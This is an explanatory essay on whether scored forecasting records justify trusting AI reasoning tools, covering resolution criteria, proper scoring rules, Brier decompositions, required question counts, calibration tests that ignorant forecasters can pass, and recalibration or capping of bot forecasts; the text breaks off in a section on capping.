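# Forecasting track records as evidence that an AI reasoning tool can be trusted

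## What a scored forecasting record is and what it is meant to prove

A forecasting track record is a set of forecasts by one forecaster, with the outcome and a score for each. The forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a rocket will launch by the end of the month, and the forecaster can be a person, a group or a computer program. Meteorologists were the first to keep such records. Researchers who study political judgment adopted the practice in the 1980s, and AI systems have acquired track records in the last few years. Developers and journalists cite these systems' scores as evidence that a system reasons well and that people can rely on its answers. How strong that evidence is depends on how the scores were produced.

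### The life of a question

On 17 April 2023, SpaceX called off a launch of its Starship rocket because of a frozen valve. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the record of a question that a forecasting website opened that day, "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" Under the resolution criteria (the rules for deciding the outcome), the answer was Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Starship lifted off on 20 April, and the question resolved Yes that day. The rocket exploded about four minutes into its flight, but this did not affect the resolution (the ruling on the outcome) because the criteria covered only the departure from the pad.

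Much of the work goes into wording questions precisely. Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities without staking money, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define every term, name an authoritative source for the outcome, and plan for the case in which that source stops publishing. A question should also pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively whether the criteria had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails, since countries now seldom declare war. For a theme as broad as the decline of the United States, Metaculus recommends several narrow questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of national output. Metaculus staff, never the question's author, rule on the outcome. They normally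 reject a question that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, so the questions in a record tend to be quick to check.

The answer to even a well-made question can depend on an easily missed detail. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and may first submit it confidentially. *Will OpenAI file for an IPO by May 22 2026?*, from the data site Struct, reproduces the rules of a prediction market on a similar question. Those rules count a confidential submission only if OpenAI confirms it or credible reports establish it within the market's time limit, so a filing made in time but revealed too late counts as No. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, OpenAI announced that it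 had "recently" submitted one but did not give the date. Under rules like these, forecasters have to predict whether a filing will become public in time as well as whether it will be made.

Once a question is open, forecasters record their probabilities. Timing matters because a Starship forecast made on 19 April could draw on two more days of news than one made on 17 April. To limit such differences, the tournament described in Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) kept every question open for 24 hours and counted only each forecaster's last entry. Halawi and colleagues ran a backtest, which uses past questions whose outcomes are already public. They gave their AI system only news from before a chosen date, repeated this for up to five dates per question, and averaged the results. In a live test, the forecaster commits to a probability before anyone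 knows the answer. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a standing set of 1,000 questions for live tests of AI systems.

The Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Starship a 70% chance of launching scored 0.09 when it launched, and would have scored 0.49 if it hadn't. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

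A score on a single question is nearly worthless as evidence, because we see only whether the event happened, not how probable it was. Suppose the true chance of a launch was 70%. Over many such cases, a forecaster who said 70% would average 0.21, and one who said 60% would average 0.22. On any single question, the better forecaster would score either 0.09 or 0.49, so only an average over many questions can reveal a difference of 0.01. Halawi and colleagues averaged over 914 questions and reported 0.179 for their system, against 0.149 for the pooled forecasts of people who answered the same questions.

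The comparison with other forecasters on the same questions is essential. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, the claim that a system "gets 85% of questions right" is meaningless without knowing how hard the questions were; a perfect score on whether the sun will rise tomorrow shows no skill. An average Brier score also depends on difficulty, so 0.15 might be excellent on close elections and poor on questions where almost everyone already knows the answer.

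### Where the records come from

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score to settle an old dispute among weather forecasters about how to grade their work. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that under many grading systems a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what he expected, and he wanted a formula that did not reward this. His example was a set of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the range now usual for yes-or-no questions. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later applied the idea to politics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts since the 1980s and found that on average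 they did little better than chance. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore then led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services between 2011 and 2015.

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, where it meant a person selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters are now the usual human standard for AI systems. Tetlock is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI progress and nuclear risk (*About FRI*). FRI also maintains ForecastBench, the live test by Karger and colleagues. When FRI introduced itself, it described the early research on forecasting as a proof of concept, done under conditions that researchers had chosen to give the cleanest possible evidence.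 People mostly put questions to AI tools under messier conditions.

Most of the questions come from prediction markets and from forecasting sites without trading, such as Metaculus. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 70 cents, the price implies a probability of about 70%. Metaculus pools its users' probabilities into a crowd forecast, and also hires professional forecasters as a stronger comparison group. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that the site has gathered more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over twelve years. ForecastBench takes questions from both kinds of site. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it also adds questions that a program generates from databases of economic figures,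 share prices and armed conflicts.

An AI forecaster usually has two parts. The base model is an unmodified general language model, such as GPT or Claude. The scaffold is the program around it, which searches for news, splits the task into pieces, and combines several forecasts into one. Metaculus tests base models with almost no scaffold. It gives each model the question, its criteria, today's date and a summary of recent news. Metaculus then prompts the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, one that leads to Yes, and finally a probability. Outside developers enter systems with much more elaborate scaffolds. One of these, GreeneiBot2, won the spring 2026 tournament, in which the pooled forecasts of the best bots came within statistical error of those of ten professionals. Its maker says it runs several search services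 in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the outcome, and combines the results of repeated runs. GreeneiBot2's score measures the base model and scaffold together, so it is little evidence of how well the base model forecasts on its own.

### Why forecasts appeal to people who want to test reasoning

Most tests of AI systems consist of fixed questions with known answers. Those answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat them without reasoning. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because their answers don't exist yet when the model makes its forecast. Metaculus makes this point about FutureEval, its programme of live tests, and adds that question writers can keep raising the difficulty by asking about narrower or more distant events. Forecasts are also graded against what happens, though a person still has to apply the resolution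 criteria. Judges don't have to decide whether an argument sounds convincing, which is an advantage with systems that write fluently whether or not they are right.

Metaculus concludes that *FutureEval* shows how far people can trust an AI system's forecast that an event is likely or that a risk is small enough to ignore. Metaculus also describes forecasting as "an unfalsifiable test of real reasoning", presumably meaning a test that nobody can fake.

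Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, argued in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) for using AI systems on real forecasts early. Evaluators would then have a long record for judging whether the systems, and the organisations behind them, deserve trust. The essay conceded that forecasts more than a year ahead offer no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to rely on human judgment and lessons from shorter forecasts. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* treats forecasting as a comparatively easy case because forecasts can be checked against events, whereas it is hard to check whether a piece of conceptual analysis has clarified something or only feels satisfying. Forethought expects that an "impressive, legible track record" will help good forecasting tools to spread. It also warns of trust lock-in, in which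 a mediocre tool wins trust early and keeps it because people trust what others already use. These two points are in tension, because a legible record that is flattering but unsound could win a mediocre tool that early trust just as effectively as a sound record could.

Forethought's most concrete proposal, in *Design Sketches* (2025), is a browser tool for "reliability tracking" that would extend scoring from forecasts to public statements of every kind. The tool would collect a public figure's past statements, sort a dated sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and use a language model to check whether the claims agreed with primary sources, the predictions came true and the person kept the promises. It would then display a rating for each type of statement, and might warn that someone is dependable on one topic but habitually overpromises on another. Forethought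 estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. For AI systems, it proposes public tests that would include scores for stated probabilities, across many subjects and degrees of ambiguity.

Forethought thinks a tool that rates people's reliability is more or less feasible with present technology, but it names three technical difficulties. Many statements are vague, so the tool could average over their plausible meanings. People dispute the truth on controversial topics, so users could choose which sources to trust. People who know they are being rated will also adapt, by making only safe, dull claims or by deleting old statements that have aged badly. The tool should therefore also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. Forethought thinks the social obstacles may be bigger. People may not care enough to use the tool, and those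 it rates as unreliable will have good reason to discredit it, and some may sue.

A forecasting question looks like a special case of this proposal, one where somebody has dealt with the first two difficulties in advance. Precise criteria for resolving the question remove most of the vagueness, and a named source settles most disputes about the truth. The third difficulty remains because a forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can pick the safe ones, much as a politician can stick to platitudes.

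### The steps from a score to trust

A person who relies on an AI tool because of its forecasting record makes an argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. The tool's scores are good.
2. The scores are good because the tool tracks the truth.
3. The tool will go on tracking the truth.
4. It will do so on the questions that the user brings to it.

Each of the following sections tests one of these steps. The first takes more than arithmetic, because whether a score is "good" depends on the choice of questions, the comparison group and a set of rulings. The second is an explanation of the score, but a tool can also score well by luck or by copying a market price that other people worked out. The third is a prediction about a product whose developer may replace the base model within months.

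The fourth is where most users stand. Astral Codex Ten, for example, asked a tool by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool took five minutes, cost eight dollars, and returned 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how the ambiguous wording was read. The agreement is reassuring up to a point, but three forecasters who reason from the same evidence can make the same mistake. The question can't be scored until the late 2030s at the earliest. It may never be scored, because the United States does not routinely count colds across its population. The FutureSearch answer included this caveat.

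## How scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Whether a tool scores well depends on the formula that turns its forecasts into scores, and some formulas give the best scores to forecasters who exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability other than the one it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

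### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event, so the forecaster controls only (q − p)². That term is zero when the report q equals the belief p and positive otherwise.

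The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p.

The table's example is an event with a true chance of 70%. The table also includes two measures that look reasonable but don't reward honest probabilities: accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, and absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome.

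| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected accuracy (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 70% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 70% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 70% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 70% | 0.30 |

Accuracy is the same in every row because any report above 50% counts as right whenever the event happens. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score but exaggerating it to certainty does equally well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends using accuracy as a sanity check and never as the main measure. On a list of unlikely disasters, a tool that always says 1% and one that always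 says 40% have identical accuracy. Absolute error is worse, since a forecaster who believes 70% does best by saying 100%.

A proper rule can also fail to reward honest probabilities because of how people use the scores. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a threshold would again reward misreporting. With AI systems, the incentive works mostly through developers, who train and select systems by their scores.

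### Confident errors

The Brier and log rules differ in how heavily they penalize forecasts that are confident and wrong. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81, 99% gets 0.98, and 99.9% gets 0.998. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so raising the forecast from 99% to 100% adds only 0.02 to the penalty. The log scores for the same three forecasts are −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity.

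A good Brier score is very weak evidence that a tool gets small risks right, which matters for Metaculus's claim that a forecasting record shows when people can safely ignore a small risk. Suppose a tool gives 0.1% to risks that happen about 1% of the time. This tenfold understatement adds only 0.00008 to its expected Brier score, less than a hundredth of what a forecaster adds by saying 60% when the true probability is 70%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the tenfold understatement is about two-thirds of the penalty for saying 60% instead of 70%.

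The log score has its own drawback. A single 0% forecast ruins a whole record if the event is ruled to have happened, even if that ruling is mistaken. MacKay thinks this harshness is sometimes fair, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result goes bankrupt. His mathematics department at York switched its football forecasting tournament from Brier to log scores after 2014, and some players put 100% on one result near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

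When a question has more than two possible answers, the rules can also rank two broadly correct forecasts differently. MacKay imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a defeat. Another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster has the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score because it also depends on how the remaining probability was spread.

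Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited questions. For example, if 99 in 100 events of some kind happen, a forecaster who always says 100% averages a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of minus infinity, while one who always says 80% averages 0.046 and −0.24. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score but worse on the log score. Paleka and colleagues advise evaluators to report both scores, along with calibration.

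### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

An evaluator computes calibration error and discrimination by grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, and the forecaster has no influence on it.

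Here is an invented record of 100 questions:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Contribution to calibration error | Contribution to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004 | 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004 | 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036 |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0.008 | 0.072 |

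Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple way to read these numbers. Each stated probability is replaced with how often the events given that probability actually happened, so 10% becomes 20% and 90% becomes 80%. The corrected forecasts score 0.178, and the improvement of 0.008 is the calibration error. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the difference of 0.072 between that score and 0.178 is the discrimination.

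This forecaster is overconfident but can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and overconfidence is the easier fault to fix. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can fix calibration afterwards but can't supply missing discrimination. In 1950, Brier described a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on no more than half of the occasions to which the forecaster had given 80% or higher, and he suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. The forecaster in the example who always says 50% has no calibration error but also has no discrimination.

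The split is less reliable when a record mixes topics, as most AI records do. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the components depend on which answer counts as Yes. The choice is natural for daily rain questions, but "Will the index close above 5,000?" could just as well be "Will it close at 5,000 or below?" If the question writer had phrased the 40 unlikely events in the table the other way round, the forecaster would have said 90% on 80 questions, and 64 of them would have resolved Yes. The Brier score would still be 0.186, but the discrimination would drop from 0.072 to 0.014. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the components over many possible labellings.

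Grouping forecasts is also a problem because an AI system may never give the same probability twice. If each forecast then forms its own group, every group has an outcome frequency of 0% or 100%, and the discrimination looks perfect. Evaluators avoid this by using broad bands such as 10–20%, but the components then depend partly on where they draw the bands.

### Scores on different questions

The uncertainty term makes an average Brier score depend on the choice of questions. A forecaster who knows only that 5% of events of some kind happen, and forecasts 5% every time, has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. That looks almost four times as good as the 0.179 that Halawi and colleagues reported for their system, but it requires no insight into any particular event.

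Averaging scores across rare events and toss-ups can also hide skill at predicting the rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions at a 5% base rate and 50 that are like coin tosses. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and averages (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but gets the coin-toss questions down to 0.15, and averages (0.0475 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score despite the first's extraordinary skill, because even perfect forecasts of rare events improve on the base rate by only 0.0475 per question. A developer who tunes a system to this average will put the effort into toss-ups, even if users mostly want warnings of rare events.

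Weather forecasters have long tried to make scores comparable by dividing them by the score of a simple reference forecast, usually the historical frequency. The resulting "skill score" removes one distortion but makes the same error count more where the reference score is lower. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score whatever the chance of rain. Where it rains on half of all days, that is 4% of the reference score of 0.25, but where it rains on one day in ten, it is 11% of the reference score of 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, though for the Brier version the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. They regard scores as directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases, and MacKay likewise concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.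 Some leaderboards adjust for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions, which requires estimating how they would have scored on a common set.

### The Brier Index

Even on a common set of questions, a Brier score is hard to explain to a layperson. When FRI wrote about this in early 2026, superforecasters led ForecastBench with 0.086, and the best AI systems had 0.103. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, ask whether a gap of 0.017 is large or small, and blame the difficulty on the squared units. They propose the Brier Index:

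Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and one who says 50% every time scores 50%. The superforecasters score 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't would match the superforecasters' score. The index is different from the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has an index of 51%.

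The post originally stated that the index was strictly proper because it always moves in step with the Brier score. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected that this does not follow. On a single question, the square root undoes the squaring and leaves the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated probabilities. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an index of 58% if they report 70%, but 70% if they report 100%.

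FRI withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026 but kept the index for two reasons. First, the advantage of exaggerating shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In FRI's calculation for ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the best probability to report is very close to 70%. Second, ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so a lower average Brier score gives a higher index.

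ForecastBench averages Brier scores before converting them to an index, which prevents forecasters from ranking higher by exaggerating. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and one forecaster says 70% each time while another says 100%. Their average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30, which convert to indices of 54% and 45%, so the honest forecaster leads. If ForecastBench converted each question's score first and then averaged, the exaggerator would lead by 70% to 58%.

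FRI's reply is right about the ranking, but the index changes the apparent size of gaps and the shape of trends. FRI had drawn a straight line through the best AI scores and estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters in March 2027. The same method applied to the index gave May 2027. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that FRI claimed parity in July 2026, before either projected date.

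### How many questions a claim needs

The gap of 0.017 is still a useful test case because differences of about this size decide who leads. Whether it reflects skill depends on how much the difference between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question. MacKay shows that luck contributes a standard deviation no larger than the typical distance between their forecasts. If their forecasts usually differ by about 15 percentage points, 0.15 is a reasonable standard deviation to assume.

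The standard error of an average over N independent questions is then 0.15/√N. A gap is statistically significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Setting 1.96 × 0.15/√N equal to 0.017 gives N = (1.96 × 0.15/0.017)², or about 300 questions. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions.

With 300 questions, an observed gap of 0.017 just reaches the threshold. If the true gap is 0.017, luck will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, and the test will miss a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an evaluator needs about 600 questions.

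Small tournaments fall far short of this. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup contest, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a lead of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and he concluded he had probably been lucky.

All these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, which forecasting questions often aren't. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that in September 2024 forecasts American politics and economics for 2025. The answers to many of its questions, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments, depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who guesses the winner correctly gains on all of those questions, so many good scores may come from one lucky guess.

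Suppose that 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, that the questions in each group depend on a shared event, and that score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent questions. The 300 questions therefore provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the number needed to detect a gap of 0.017 rises from 300 to 1,650.

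FRI says that ForecastBench covers enough subjects and time spans to contain many effectively independent questions. Yet in a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, where one war can decide many answers. Adding questions about the same months helps little if the same few events determine the answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that no single election or pandemic can determine the whole record.

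## Hedging and calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows almost nothing about the events can still be well calibrated, so even a record with many independent questions can look good for the wrong reason. Forecasters usually do this by hedging: they word claims so vaguely that no outcome could count against them, keep probabilities near 50% or the base rate (how often such events usually happen), or avoid forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

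Nobody can score a vague forecast such as "Tensions may well rise", because it has no probability and no resolution criteria. An AI tool's written answer may contain many such phrases around a single number, and the tool's track record covers only the number. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Tetlock's finding that optimistic experts gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. If the experts had said only "likely" or "a real danger", Tetlock could not have measured how far off they were.

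Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who shades an honest probability towards 50% gets a worse expected score. Saying 60% instead of 90% adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score. AI systems may well lose points this way. In one of its early tournaments, Metaculus noticed that its professionals were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. But a forecaster who knows only the base rate and reports it is being honest, and loses only to people who know more. Capping extreme forecasts has little effect on either the Brier or the log score. Believing 99.9% and saying 97% adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score and 0.026 to the expected log penalty.

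Calibration is much easier to achieve. A calibration chart plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them, and if a forecaster always gives the base rate, the results will fall on the diagonal.

### The hundred cardinals

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a papal election in which forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one cardinal will be elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated whoever wins. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. If a front-runner wins, the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the 0.5% forecasts never do, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite having said something useful.

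| Forecaster | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| Five front-runners at 10%, the rest at 0.5% | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

Both proper scoring rules rank the informed forecaster first. The example is a slightly unfair test of calibration, since the share of five forecasts that come true can be 0% or 20% but never 10%. Over many conclaves in which a front-runner won half the time, the 10% forecasts would come true 10% of the time, and the informed forecaster would look calibrated too. The chart would still give no reason to prefer the informed forecaster to the uninformed one.

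Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and in Murphy's decomposition the whole difference is discrimination. Foster and Vohra's survey adds a forecaster who says 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days. This forecaster is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 0.01, and is far more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

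### How to pass a calibration test in complete ignorance

A forecaster who tries to be calibrated by always saying 50% has to know that it rains half the time. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even this base rate.

Forecasting can be treated as a game in which the forecaster states a probability of rain each day, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether it rains. *U-Calibration* (2023) explains that if the method is a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster draws the probability at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the draw.

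A later method by Foster, which *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes, draws between two neighbouring probabilities. A small example shows why this works:

1. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally for each. If it rained on five of the ten days given 30%, that value has a surplus of two rainy days, because three would have been right.
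2. The value 0% can never have a shortfall of rain, and 100% can never have a surplus. So unless some value is exactly right, in which case the forecaster can use it, there must be a value with a surplus directly below one with a shortfall. Suppose that 30% has a surplus of two days and 40% a shortfall of two.
3. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 40%. If it rains, the surplus at 30% grows by 0.7 or the shortfall at 40% shrinks by 0.6, so the total error grows by 0.05 on average. If it stays dry, the surplus shrinks by 0.3 or the shortfall grows by 0.4, and the average growth is again 0.05.
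4. The opponent's choice of weather therefore makes no difference. The growth of 0.05 is half the distance between the two values, so a finer scale makes it as small as the forecaster likes. When the surplus and the shortfall differ in size, the forecaster uses a weighted coin.

At no point does the forecaster look at the sky. The tally of past forecasts and outcomes is enough.

Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey gives a shorter and more abstract proof. Suppose the opponent had to announce a plan first, including how they would randomise. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain, report the nearest value on the scale, and end up calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, moving first is no disadvantage in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. So the forecaster must also have a random method that works against every plan without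 hearing it first.

The method in this theorem needs many forecasts, because its calibration error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes about four times as many. It also needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas bots in a tournament answer many questions before the first one resolves. A language model is unlikely to be running such a procedure, but the theorem still matters because it shows that passing a calibration test proves little about what a forecaster knows.

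### Tests that ignorance can and can't pass

A natural fix is to check calibration on subsets of the record. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days followed by two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but it always rains after two dry days, so an examiner who checks only those days will find the forecast miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra report that this fix fails in general. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

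Sandroni also proved, more broadly, that if a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably. With a single forecast, the reason is that the examiner can't fail someone who says 70% when the event doesn't happen, because a forecaster who knew the true chance was 70% would see the same outcome 30% of the time. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, since the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. In 2008, Shmaya extended the result to practically any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

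Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem on their own. The best achievable log score depends on how unpredictable the events are, and an examiner who knew that would already know much about the answers. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster in isolation.

Some tests do screen out ignorant forecasters, but they have drawbacks. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that also examines what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. An evaluator can't get those predictions from a pundit, but could in principle rerun an AI system on altered news. Foster and Vohra warn that an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time to fail a related test by Olszewski and Sandroni. Another approach relies on limited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised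 a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a factoring problem for which no efficient method is known.

Comparing a forecaster with a second one is more practical. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a cross-calibration test, which groups events by what both forecasters said. For example, one group might contain all the months in which one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rising unemployment and the other gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if such disagreements keep recurring, at least one forecaster must fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the other does, while an ignorant forecaster tested alongside them fails in all but a mathematically small set of possible worlds.

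The guarantee weakens if neither forecaster knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that several ignorant forecasters can all pass a comparative test designed never to reject a true expert. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters almost never both pass, but it also fails some true experts. The method also needs a lot of data. Telling a 40% frequency from a 30% one at the 95% level takes about 90 questions on which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%.

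### Calibration added afterwards

A developer can make a tool look calibrated by using a short program to adjust the probabilities it produces. The usual method is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. It converts each probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the result by one constant, adds another, and converts back. The developer chooses the two constants that best fit the known outcomes of a set of questions. With nothing added, a multiplier of 1.5 changes 70% to 78% and 10% to about 4%, while a multiplier below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%.

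Metaculus applied this two-constant correction to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. In the first quarter alone, 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions, according to Wilson and Bash of Metaculus. Recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The improvement was about as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench, though the questions differed. A disputed 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting also depended on recalibration.

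The correction is honest and gives users better probabilities, but it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged as long as the multiplier is positive. If a bot gave 60% both to a launch that happened and to one that didn't, the two forecasts will still be equal after the correction. A good calibration chart may therefore reflect two constants that the developer fitted to old questions, and provide little evidence of how the model reasons.

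### When a cap is prudent

Capping is an even simpler correction. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* collected answers from 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, capping correlated with score more strongly than any other feature did (0.48). About seven of the top 15 bots (47%) capped their forecasts, compared with about four in the lower half (29%), a difference of only about three bots.

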